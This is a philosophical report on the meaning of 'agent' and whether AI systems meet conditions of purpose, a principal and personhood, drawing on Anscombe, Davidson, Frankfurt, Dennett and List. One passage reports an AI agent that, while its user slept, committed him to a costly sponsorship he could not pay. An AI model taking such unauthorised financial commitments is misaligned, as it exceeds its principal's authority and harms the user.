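# What Agency Requires: Purpose, a Principal, Personhood, and Whether Artificial Systems Can Meet These Conditions

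## What "agent" means, and the three conditions in dispute

The word "agent" can mean something that acts, or someone who acts for somebody else. Philosophers mostly use "agency" to mean the ability to act, while lawyers and economists mostly use it to mean a relationship in which one party acts for another, called the principal. Computer scientists took up the word "agent" in the 1970s, and technology companies now sell "AI agents". These are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, usually with a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) and tools such as a web browser.

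People asked whether animals, companies and simpler machines were agents before they asked the same about such systems. Their answers depend on three conditions, each of which some writers have thought essential: that an agent has a purpose, that it has a principal, and that it is a person. These conditions are hard to assess while the meaning of "agent" keeps changing.

### The dictionary senses

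*Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary* (1913) begins its entry for "agent" with three senses. The first is one who exerts power or has the power to act, as in Dryden's line "Heaven made us agents, free to good or ill". The second is one who acts for another, or in their place, with their authority. The third is an active power or cause, such as heat.

Modern dictionaries keep all three senses but order them differently. The entry for *agent* in the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary starts with a person whose job is to manage other people's affairs, and later lists people and things that have an important effect, and chemicals such as cleaning agents. It also includes the grammatical sense, in which the agent is whoever or whatever does the action of the verb. In "the dog bit the postman", the dog is the agent and the postman is the patient. Merriam-Webster adds a computer application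 that automates tasks, and "a means or instrument by which a guiding intelligence achieves a result".

All of these go back to the Latin verb *agere*, whose meanings included driving cattle, doing, performing and transacting. According to Merriam-Webster, its medieval Latin participle *agens* meant both something capable of producing an effect and a person with authority to act for another. So the ambiguity is older than the English word, and etymology is no reason to treat one sense as proper and the other as a metaphor.

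The rest of this report distinguishes three senses of "agent." An agent in the *capacity sense* is something that can act, whether or not it acts for anyone else. An agent in the *representative sense* is one who acts on behalf of a principal. Bleach and heat are agents only in the *causal sense*, meaning that they produce effects.

### One party or two

When "agent" means someone who can act, "Ann is an agent" describes Ann alone, as "Ann is awake" does. "Ann is Paul's agent in the sale of his house" relates two parties and a task. In logical notation, the first is C(a) and the second is R(a, p, m), with places for the agent, the principal and the task. If the task is fixed, this becomes a two-place relation between Ann and Paul.

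The representative sense relates an agent to a principal and a task, so if Ann is an agent in this sense, we can ask whose agent she is and for what. She can be Paul's agent for selling his house but not his car, and she can have other principals too. If Paul dismisses her, she stops being his agent, even though her abilities haven't changed. None of this is true of the capacity sense. Ordinary speech obscures the difference because it often leaves out the principal and the task. "Ann is an estate agent" seems to describe Ann alone, but it names her occupation, which she keeps even when she has no clients and so isn't acting as anyone's agent.

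The "instrument" sense of "agent" in Merriam-Webster also relates two parties, since an instrument is always somebody's, but it requires neither authority nor consent. A forger's printing press is an agent in this sense, and so is a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel. When people loosely call machines "agents of" their makers or users, they often use the word in this sense, which falls short of representation.

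### Three candidate conditions

A condition is *necessary* for being an agent if nothing that lacks it is an agent, and *sufficient* if everything that has it is one. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient. Someone who says that agency requires a purpose, a principal or personhood is claiming that the condition is necessary, which leaves open whether it is also sufficient.

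A *purpose* is what an action is for. It can be an intention, which someone holds in mind and which guides action and connects it to reasons. It can also be a simpler goal, as in goal-directed behaviour, where a thing brings about the same outcome by changing what it does as circumstances change.

A *principal* is the one on whose behalf an agent in the representative sense acts.

*Personhood* has two meanings, which often apply to the same being. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. A moral person is a being whose capacities make it responsible for its actions and owed respect in its own right. We can test the three proposed conditions against six ordinary cases.

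| Case | Has a purpose? | Has a principal? | Is a person? | Sense in which people call it an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman planting her own garden | Yes | No | Legally and morally | Capacity |
| An estate agent selling a client's house | Yes | Yes, the client | Legally and morally | Capacity and representative |
| A company | Yes, though perhaps only its members' | Only when it acts for another party | Legally; morally in dispute | Capacity and, at times, representative |
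| A dog digging for a bone | Yes, a goal | No | Not legally; morally, on most views, no | Capacity |
| A thermostat | In dispute: it holds a temperature, but its maker and user chose the point of doing so | No | No | Capacity, among computer scientists |
| A cleaning agent | Only its user's | No | No | Causal |

None of the three conditions holds for every example in the right-hand column. The cleaning agent has no purpose of its own, the gardener has no principal, and the dog is not a person. Nor is any of the conditions sufficient for every sense of "agent", because the gardener has a purpose and is a person but represents nobody.

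That result is limited, because a word with several senses was unlikely to have one condition common to all of them, and much of the result depends on the bleach. The cases are easier to sort once the causal sense is set aside. For the capacity sense, the gardener shows that a principal is unnecessary. Purpose fits the cases down to the dog, the thermostat is the hard case, and anyone who makes personhood necessary has to say that the dog does not really act. For the representative sense, a principal is necessary by definition, and the dispute is over whether the representative must also have purposes or be a person. The only cases above with a principal are persons in law, but that reflects the choice of examples. Merriam-Webster's legal entry uses the phrase "person or entity" and includes banks and labor unions. A program that books its user's flights would be a more informative case,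 and people disagree about it.

### Two opposite meanings of "agentic"

The adjective "agentic" shows how much the senses of "agent" can differ. Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes experiments he began at Yale in the early 1960s. A volunteer played the "teacher" in what he took to be a study of memory. Each time a "learner" in the next room made a mistake, the experimenter told the volunteer to give the learner an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps of 15 to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Almost two-thirds of the volunteers continued to 450 volts, many in visible distress.

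To explain this, Milgram introduced the "agentic state", in which a person "sees himself as an agent for carrying out another person's wishes". He contrasted it with autonomy, in which a person sees himself as acting on his own. People in the agentic state stop regarding themselves as responsible, and a typical volunteer said afterwards that he had just been doing what he was told.

In current writing about AI, the word means nearly the reverse of what Milgram meant by it. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes a definition that originated at OpenAI, based on how far a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments "with limited direct supervision". A program that followed every order exactly and never acted on its own would rank near the top of Milgram's scale and near the bottom of OpenAI's. Richard Whitt,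 whose proposal Bent also reports, used "agenticity" for the ability to pursue goals and "agentiality" for the degree to which a system has authority to represent its user, which he called a measure of relationship.

Psychologists can also confuse the senses of "agent". *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action and results* (2024) describes the agentic state as something "deferred to the authority issuing the orders", but in Milgram's account the authority is the one party who is not in that state. Milgram himself switched between senses in his opening chapter. He calls the obedient volunteer "the agent of external authority", and a few paragraphs later the "human agent" whom the volunteer no longer notices is the man who designed the experiment.

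Milgram's volunteers could still act. They read out the word pairs clearly and pressed the switches carefully, and Milgram allowed that an element of free choice decides whether a person enters the agentic state. But on his theory, they came to see their actions as the experimenter's rather than their own.

The theory has critics. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report two findings that are awkward for it. Volunteers who obeyed fully later assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than themselves. And the experimenter's polite requests to continue generally worked, while his only direct order led people to refuse. Grzyb and Dolinski still think the theory is sound, partly because the volunteers assigned responsibility only after the event. Their own experiment modestly supports it. They had some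 participants teach the learner before testing him, hoping they would feel more responsible for his mistakes. Of these participants, 9 of 40 refused to go on to 150 volts, compared with 4 of 40 who only tested him. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, though those who had taught needed significantly more prodding.

### Definitions in computing

Bent traces the first indexed use of "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues, who described a program component as an active agent that plays its role on cue according to a script. Two decades later, Hewitt remarked that the question of what an agent is had become embarrassing for agent researchers. A 1994 survey reports the remark, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes the survey in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). Willison adds that he once asked for definitions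 on Twitter and received 211.

Most academic definitions use the capacity sense of "agent" but differ over how much it covers. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe an agent as something that receives percepts from its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. They add a performance measure, the criteria that determine how successful the agent is. They see little use in asking the agent to judge its own performance, since some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. Their account requires neither a principal nor personhood. It includes purpose only as a standard of success, which may belong to whoever judges the agent rather than to the agent itself.

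David Poole and Alan Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1*, define an agent more broadly, as anything that acts in an environment. Whether it acts *intelligently* depends, among other things, on whether its actions suit its goals and circumstances. Willison quotes a version of the definition that lists worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries. In the first edition of their textbook, the section *Agents* also includes the wind and gravity, which lets in the causal sense of "agent". To recover the distinction, the section separates "purposive" agents, which prefer some states of the world to others, from the rest, which it groups together as nature. On this account, treating something as purposive, even a dog, is a modelling assumption that may suit one application and not another. The second edition, in *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical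 Control*, drops wind and gravity from the examples, keeps the lamp and adds corporations.

The representative sense appears in the industry's definitions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and its *New tools for building agents* (2025) uses almost the same words. But OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* uses the other sense, defining an AI agent as a system that can plan, decide and act independently to achieve a goal within guardrails that humans set. That definition doesn't mention acting on a user's behalf.

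"On your behalf" can mean in your place and with your authority, or only for your benefit. In the second sense, even a dishwasher works on its owner's behalf. The legal relationship between agent and principal also involves consent and control, and OpenAI's sentence mentions neither. Others in the industry compare agents to people. *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"*, Willison's collection of such definitions, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said in 2025 that one should think of an agent almost like an employee or an intern. An employee has an employer and is also a person, so the comparison suggests both a principal and personhood without arguing for either.

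Willison himself defines an LLM agent (one built on a large language model) as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model outputs a request for an action, such as running a piece of code. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The goal gives the loop a stopping point. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because in some systems one model sets goals for another. His definition therefore uses "agent" in the capacity sense and does not require a human principal. Although he calls these systems agents, he denies that they have agency as humans do. He writes that AI agents, unlike people, cannot form their own goals and intentions or take responsibility for what they do.

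Bent wants a stricter threshold, with three minimum requirements:

- *Environmental impact.* The system takes actions that alter its environment in lasting ways that others can observe or measure.
- *Goal-directed behaviour.* It serves defined objectives, adapts its goals to the environment, and pursues them through planning and execution in several steps.
- *State awareness.* It keeps a representation of its environment from one interaction to the next and updates it, and the representation influences its decisions.

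Simple chatbots, basic classifiers and static expert systems (older programs that apply a fixed set of rules) fail Bent's requirements. A robot vacuum cleaner passes, since it stores a map and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. A thermostat would presumably fail because it has a fixed target and plans nothing, so Bent disagrees with Poole and Mackworth about one of the simplest cases. A system's objectives may come from outside or within it, and the requirements mention neither a principal nor a person. Bent avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight and uses "agenticness" instead. The proposal is least firm on language models with tools, the systems that prompted it. Bent writes that they "may cross the threshold" if they show goal-directed behaviour beyond simple pattern matching, but she offers no test for telling the two apart.

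### Inferring one sense from the other

The ability to act does not give a system a principal. Suppose a travel company advertises an AI agent that searches for flights, compares them and buys a ticket without supervision. The phrase "AI agent" does not justify a customer in concluding that the system acts on her behalf. An airline could run the same software with instructions to fill its most expensive seats, and the system would be just as capable.

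The opposite mistake starts from the relationship. The company describes the system as the customer's booking agent, and someone infers that it must have purposes of its own or be a person. The inference could be sound, since perhaps only something with purposes, or only a person, can represent another party. But that is a substantial claim that needs its own argument, and the word "agent" in the advertisement is no evidence for it. In law, too, calling someone an agent does not by itself create the legal relationship.

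The mistake is easiest to miss when "agent" occurs twice in one argument. For example, someone might argue that agents owe their principals loyalty, that this program is an agent, and that it therefore owes its user loyalty. In the first premise, "agent" means a representative, but an engineer who supplies the second means that the program runs tools in a loop.

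## The view that an agent is something that acts for reasons

Among philosophers, the most influential account of agents in the capacity sense makes purpose the central condition and sets a high standard for it. On this account, an agent is something that can act intentionally, which usually means acting for a reason. A woman who waters her beans because she wants them to survive the week is an agent.

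The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Both explained action in terms of intentional action, but they disagreed about what a reason is. The standard *theory* of action, which developed from Davidson's work, holds that reasons are mental states that cause what we do.

### Anscombe's question

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it asks for the person's reason for acting. A man at a pump may reply that he is filling the tank for the house, but a man who has just sneezed can only mention the dust, which is a cause and not a reason. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social", and it does start from what one person can ask another.

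The question doesn't apply if the agent replies, "I didn't know I was doing that." Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, gives the example of someone who sprays his lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. If you ask why he is spraying grass killer, he can only be surprised, but if you ask why he is spraying the lawn, he has an answer. So he sprays the lawn intentionally and the grass killer unintentionally, though he makes only one set of movements. The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk of the body as one falls asleep, or when the only answer gives a cause or a piece of evidence. It does apply when the answer is "For no particular reason," which Anscombe compared to answering "None" when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket.

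In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each step gives his reason for the one before. She then changed the story so that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. This reply gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so it isn't the kind of answer that, by her definition, marks an action as intentional. But that seems to excuse him too easily, and she went on to ask whether people can determine what their intentions are just by saying so. The same question arises about Milgram's volunteers, who said they had only done what they were told.

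### Reasons as causes

In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection whose first essay dates from 1963, Davidson agreed that a reason makes sense of an action from the agent's point of view. He analysed a reason as a pair of mental states. One is a "pro attitude", meaning any way of being in favour of something, from a moral principle to a passing whim. The other is a belief that the action is of the favoured kind. For example, someone who adds sage to a stew wants to improve its taste and believes that sage will do so. The cook doesn't have to reason this through first, but only needs attitudes from which he could have concluded that adding sage was desirable.

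Davidson's more controversial claim was that this pair of states causes the action. He argued that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose Ann wants to please her mother and knows that going to church would please her, but she goes only to see a friend. Either reason would make sense of what she did, but on Davidson's view, her reason for going was the one that caused her to go. If we leave causation out, he argued, we can't explain what "because" means in "she went because her friend would be there". This is the best argument for the theory, and most philosophers of action have followed him.

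Anscombe held that a motive interprets an action and does not produce it. As Singh reconstructs her view, a man who waves to get your attention understands his waving as getting your attention. That understanding is part of what makes the movement the action it is, so it can't be a separate event that causes his arm to move.

The two views also differ over whether people can be wrong about their own reasons. If reasons are causes, Ann may be mistaken about why she went to church, and her friend may know better. Anscombe denied that psychoanalysis could reveal to someone a reason he had acted on all along. Singh acknowledges that she is in the minority, partly because of psychological research that purports to show people inventing reasons for their own behaviour. The difference matters for any machine that can explain itself in fluent English, because on the causal view a good answer to "Why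 did you do that?" counts for little unless the reason given also caused the act.

### Whose action it was

Davidson also asked which events in a person's life are that person's actions. He answered that a person is the agent of an event if there is some description under which the person did it intentionally.

Davidson tested this on three ways a man might spill his coffee. He may spill it on purpose. He may spill the contents of his cup on purpose, believing that it holds tea. Or somebody may jiggle his hand. "He spilled the coffee" is true in all three cases, but in the third the spill is not his action. In the second, he didn't spill the coffee intentionally, but he did intentionally spill the contents of his cup. Since that was the same event as his spilling the coffee, the spill was his action.

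The test classifies other mistakes in the same way. If an officer sinks the *Bismarck* believing it to be the *Tirpitz*, sinking the *Bismarck* is still his action. Misreading a sign is also an action because it is a kind of reading, though nobody can misread a sign intentionally. Tripping over a rug on the way to breakfast is not an action, because the intentional walk caused the tripping but was not identical with it.

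An agent's actions therefore include many things the agent never meant to do. Suppose a program deletes a folder of family photographs while clearing out temporary files. If it was clearing out the files intentionally, then on Davidson's test it is the agent of the loss, just as the officer is the agent of the sinking. If nothing it does is intentional under any description, it caused the loss without being its agent, as a fire might have.

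Davidson admitted that he had explained agency in terms of intention, which is obscure. He looked for a mark of agency that didn't depend on intention but didn't find one.

### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself gave an example that exposes a serious gap in the causal theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber had a reason to let go, and it caused his hands to open, but he did not let go intentionally.

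Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another example, which Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The killer wanted this result and caused it, but it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. To exclude such cases, defenders of the theory have to add that reasons must cause the act *in the right way*, and then explain what the right way is.

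The case of the pigs is easier. David Armstrong suggested that events must roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning, and the gunman's reasoning ran from the trigger to the bullet to the victim, without any pigs. The climber's case is harder because the causal chain goes wrong inside him, before his hands move. Requiring that his belief and desire first make him want to loosen his hold doesn't help, because that want could unnerve him too. Davidson despaired of spelling out how beliefs and desires must cause an action for the agent to be acting for reasons.

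Anscombe thought this was to be expected. In a later essay that Singh quotes, she wrote that *any* recognisable causal connection would be a wrong one, because we could still ask whether the person had acted for the sake of the end. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks instead that we should define action by control and stop looking for the right mental causes. His reason is that both stories involve a lack of control, since the climber loses his grip and nobody can steer a herd of wild pigs. He admits that our intuitions about control don't prove this, because a causal theorist may be able to explain control in causal terms. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, for example, require that the act be guided by a plan that includes the person's intention. Di Nucci argues that further examples defeat such repairs.

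The climber example shows that the causal theory is incomplete, but not that reasons are not causes. The way the climber lets go seems odd because we assume that people usually let go of things in some other way, which may also be causal. Singh cites a paper arguing that non-causal accounts have their own deviance problem, so Anscombe's view may not avoid the difficulty either. As a result, nobody has a complete definition of acting for a reason to check machines against.

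### Frankfurt's spider

Harry Frankfurt argued against the causal theory in *The Problem of Action* (1978), which Di Nucci quotes at length. He wrote that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person guides it while it is happening, not on what came before it. He calls behaviour purposive when something is ready to adjust it and make up for interference. His example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but the car is still moving under his guidance because he is prepared and able to intervene.

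Some purposive movements of a person's body are not the person's own doing. For example, when your pupils widen in dim light, a mechanism in your eyes makes the adjustment. So Frankfurt distinguished movements that the agent guides from those guided only by some mechanism within the agent.

The same distinction applies to much simpler creatures. Frankfurt compared a spider walking along with a spider whose legs a boy is moving with strings. Only the first spider is doing something. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of teaching slides, quotes him as saying that this contrast and the corresponding one in people "are the same". Few people think a spider has a belief and a desire from which it could have reasoned that walking was desirable. So if the contrasts are the same, having reasons can't be what makes the difference in people.

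The usual reply is to separate purposive movement from intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can take the standard theory as an account of *intentional* agency and allow for simpler kinds, including some that need no mental representations. *questions about intentional action* (2009), a set of teaching notes, adds that spiders qualify if a theory of intentional action is about whatever an agent guides, but not if it is about what agents do self-consciously and deliberately.

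This reply succeeds, but it narrows the theory. Davidson offered his test as a way to tell which events are actions. If the spider acts, its walking is an action that isn't intentional under any description, so the test doesn't identify all actions. Acting for reasons would then be sufficient for agency but not necessary.

A defender could instead deny that the spider acts, but that is hard to defend. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, so the dog digging for its bone would not be acting either. Others credit animals with such states where that best explains their behaviour. But a simpler drive will sometimes explain it equally well, as Kim Sterelny has argued. It seems better to count the spider as an agent and say that acting for reasons is a special kind of agency.

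### Intentions and plans

Some intentions don't fit easily into a theory built from beliefs and desires. In Davidson's example, someone intends to build a squirrel house but never nails two boards together, so there is no action for his reasons to have caused. Davidson had once expected intention without action to be simple to explain, but he later found it the hardest kind of intention to explain and came to think that the other kinds depended on it.

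Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gave intentions a role distinct from that of desires. A desire is one consideration among others when we decide what to do, while an intention settles what we will do. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, illustrates this with a train at eight o'clock and a concert across town at the same time. A person can rationally want to catch the train and want to hear the concert, but cannot rationally intend to do both.

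Suppose a woman decides to go to the concert. She stops weighing it against the train, unless she learns something new, and rules out plans that would clash with it. She also has to get there, so she forms smaller intentions, such as leaving work early and catching a particular bus. If she never thought about how to get there, we would begin to doubt that she intended to go. People need intentions like this because they have limited time and attention and can't reconsider everything at every moment, and because other people need to know what they will do.

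Most philosophers of action now accept that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Bratman's account is also easier than Davidson's to apply to a machine, because it is hard to say what would show that a program desires something. We can more easily see whether it keeps to a plan, looks for means to carry it out, and drops options that conflict with decisions it has already made.

### Can artificial systems act for reasons?

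Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no artificial system meets Davidson's conditions. To have beliefs and desires, a system must have states that are *about* things. Longin argues that a program's states, like a map, are about things only because people made them so, whereas Davidson's theory requires states whose meaning comes from the system itself.

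His paper predates today's language models, but better performance would not answer his objection, which concerns where a system's meanings come from. The weak point is his appeal to Davidson, whose definition of a reason doesn't specify where the belief or the pro attitude comes from. A child takes many beliefs from her parents and still acts on them. Longin needs a separate argument that states with borrowed meaning can't cause actions as reasons do. His comparison with maps doesn't supply one, since a map does nothing by itself.

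Patrick Butlin reaches a more favourable conclusion in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024). Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems, which try out actions and adjust themselves to increase a numerical reward, can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Some of these systems only learn which action tends to be rewarded in which situation. Others also use a model of their environment to predict what each action would lead to before they choose, and Butlin argues that what these systems do can reasonably be called acting for reasons.

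A chess program that searches ahead shows why this is plausible. It represents a move as leading to a won position and gives that position a high value, and together these cause it to make the move. They look much like Davidson's pair of a belief and a pro attitude. It is less clear that the stored value amounts to favouring anything. But Davidson counted even a passing whim as a pro attitude, so a defender of the standard theory can't dismiss the program just because its attitude is minimal.

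The climber's problem can also arise for a machine. Suppose a warehouse robot's planning program calculates that dropping a crate would save power. The calculation overheats a circuit, the gripper fails, and the crate falls. The robot's prediction and its preference for saving power caused the drop, but in the wrong way. An engineer can describe the right way, in which the planner selects the drop and sends a command to the gripper. So "in the right way" can have a definite meaning for a system that someone designed part by part. This helps less with language models, because nobody designed the route from input to output step by step.

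These disagreements partly reflect an assumption that a system either is an agent or isn't. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung instead treats agency as varying along several dimensions: how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. A system may score high on one and low on another. Longin also prefers a graded account. He thinks the strict conception excludes every artificial system and the loosest includes them all, so neither helps us tell such systems apart.

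A profile like Dung's is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. It suits the spider, which guides its own movements but does little long-term planning. However, it doesn't settle whether a particular system acts for reasons, because we have to know that to draw up the profile.

### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

Murray Shanahan, in *Talking about Large Language Models*, warns against taking talk of a model's beliefs literally, because a bare language model calculates which words are likely to come next, which is far from what we ordinarily mean by believing something. By contrast, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), argue that language models have internal states that count as representing the world under the leading philosophical theories of representation, and that the familiar sceptical objections fail. They found the evidence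 inconclusive on whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that desires and intentions would require.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, don't require beliefs and desires at all, because they think that this would exclude most animals. They require instead that some things be *up to* the system, as it is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch. What a cat does depends partly on what has happened to that particular cat, and an agent's history must shape its goals as well as its actions. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents. They also thought that one might build an agent by combining a model with a stored memory of its past and with tools for acting.

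Developers have since built systems along these lines. Yao describes personal AI agents that keep a memory from one session to the next, start work on a schedule, and send messages on the user's behalf. So the 2024 verdict doesn't necessarily apply to them. But a stored history is only part of what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil asked for, and an assistant may remember every conversation without those memories ever leading it to form a goal.

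Part of the dispute is about belief and desire in general. According to Daniel Dennett (discussed in the next section), a system has these states if we can successfully predict what it does by attributing them to it. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states with the right content. Davidson's language requirement rules out dogs, which plainly want things, yet it is the one requirement that a language model seems to meet easily. That is some reason to doubt that producing sentences matters most.

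### Whether a written plan is an intention

Many AI agents write out a plan before they act, and the model then receives this text as input at each step. The plan resembles an intention of the system, but it may not be one.

Anscombe describes a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. The two lists may contain exactly the same words. Suppose both say "beans" but there are peas in the basket. The shopper has made a mistake in his shopping and should put the peas back, while the detective has made a mistake in his record and should correct his list.

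A model's written plan could work in either way. Suppose the plan says to run the tests before changing the code, and the model changes the code first. If the model then goes back and runs the tests, it is treating the plan as the shopper treats his list. If it rewrites the plan to match what it did, the plan is more like the detective's record. An occasional revision proves little, since people also revise their plans when they learn something new. It matters more whether the system generally corrects its actions when they depart from the plan.

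The shopper's list is only a piece of paper, and the intention belongs to the man following it. Likewise, the text of a plan can't be a model's intention on its own. A better candidate is the text together with the system's tendency to act on it. Some of this lies outside the model, but that is no objection, because a forgetful person's plans may also depend on a notebook.

Such a system fills part of the role that Bratman described. An AI agent that breaks a task into steps and carries them out is finding means to an end, and it often keeps to that end over many steps. Keeping its plan consistent with other plans is harder. Yao recounts a newspaper report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss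 francs, about $31,000, which he couldn't pay. This was not a bad way to get him to Davos, but a person planning her own trip would have ruled it out at once because it conflicted with everything else she meant to do with her money. The agent may have known nothing about Heyneman's finances, in which case its plan was consistent with what it knew, but it had only that one plan, whereas a person has many that limit one another.

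It also matters whether the written plan affects what the model does. A model might write a sensible plan and then act as it would have acted without one. On Davidson's view, the plan would then be no part of the model's reason for acting, however well it fitted the action, just as pleasing her mother was no part of Ann's reason for going to church. To find out, one has to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes too, because the text alone doesn't show whether the plan had any effect. A later section describes experiments of this kind.

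Yao thinks that AI agents produce only a "functional illusion" of planning together with their users, because they lack normative commitments and can't share intentions or genuine common knowledge. Most of this concerns shared plans, which require more than individual plans do, so a system could be incapable of sharing plans and still have intentions. But the point about commitment applies to individual intentions too. A woman who intends to go to a concert and forgets to catch the bus has failed by a standard she set for herself. When an AI agent drops a step from its plan, its user can reasonably complain, but it is much less clear that the agent has failed by any standard of its own.

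## The view that an agent is whatever is best explained by its goals

The standard theory explains agency by the mental states that cause an agent's actions. Because nobody can observe such states directly, some philosophers and computer scientists instead ask how well we can predict and explain a system by assuming that it has goals and pursues them sensibly. On their view, a dog is an agent because we can predict where it will dig by assuming that it wants the bone, whatever is going on in its head. This account still requires a purpose, but a simple goal is enough, and the agent doesn't need language, a principal or personhood.

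### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who developed this approach, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. A computer that plays chess shows how they differ:

- *The physical stance.* We work out the next move from the laws of physics and the state of every circuit. This works in principle for anything, but for a chess computer it would take absurdly long.
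- *The design stance.* We assume that the computer works as its makers intended. Someone who has read the program can follow its instructions to the next move without knowing what the chips are made of, though the prediction will fail if the machine is faulty.
- *The intentional stance.* We assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a move that serves its end. A strong player can often predict the move this way without having seen the program, though not if the computer plays badly.

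Dennett, quoted in *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025), held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. The predictions must therefore be both useful and numerous. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses Dennett's example of a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the path directly. The paper contrasts the stone with part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

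### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

This definition seems to make agency depend on the observer. Suppose a child and an engineer watch the same robot vacuum cleaner. The child predicts its movements by assuming that it wants to return to its charger, while the engineer, who wrote the software, can predict them from the code. If being an intentional system is only a matter of useful prediction, the robot seems to be one for the child but not for the engineer. Yet whether Frankfurt's spider is walking or a boy is moving its legs with strings doesn't depend on who is watching.

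Dennett replied with a story about Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He thought they would still miss an objective pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. They could calculate the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders some shares, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

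List goes further and gives up the definition. He treats the success of goal-based explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think gravity consists in the success of their explanations. For List, the evidence is especially strong when we can't explain a system without the intentional stance. On his account we can also be wrong, since a system might be an agent even if nobody has yet managed to explain it, or might look like one by accident.

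List's account still depends partly on the observer. It allows that a system may qualify as an agent if its complexity makes other explanations practically infeasible, and what is feasible depends on who is explaining. This is harmless if infeasibility is treated as evidence of agency, because evidence always depends on what somebody knows. But infeasibility isn't enough. Accounting software may be too tangled to follow line by line and still have no goals. The goal-based explanation must also succeed, by predicting things we wouldn't otherwise expect.

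### List's three conditions for free will

List uses this method to ask what it would take for an AI system to have free will. He proposes three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

- *Intentional agency.* The system can act in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It has different courses of action open to it.
- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

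Only the first is directly about being an agent, but List thinks it implies the second. When political scientists explain a vote by the voter's goals, they assume she had several parties to choose from, compared them, and picked one. This kind of explanation makes no sense for something that had only one option.

List argues that a deterministic program can meet this condition even though its exact state fixes what it does next, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. If we specify only the system's goals, beliefs and situation, many exact states fit the description, and they may lead to different actions. But a rough description of the weather also fits many exact states that may lead to different outcomes, and the weather makes no choices. List's argument therefore works only for a system that we already have good reason to regard as an agent.

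List's test for causal control consists of two conditional statements. If I had not intended to vote yes, I would not have raised my arm, and if I had intended to vote yes in other similar circumstances, I would still have raised it. The second statement may help with Davidson's climber, whose wish to be rid of the other man unnerved him so much that he let go. On a calmer day, the same wish might have left his grip unchanged, in which case the wish doesn't reliably make him let go. But a climber so nervous that the wish would always loosen his grip would wrongly pass the test.

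For language models, the first condition is the hardest to assess. They may give inconsistent answers to different users, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate internal representations may help a system predict text, so training could produce beliefs as a by-product. Whether it has done so is then largely an empirical question. List aims to provide criteria and doesn't claim that any current system has free will.

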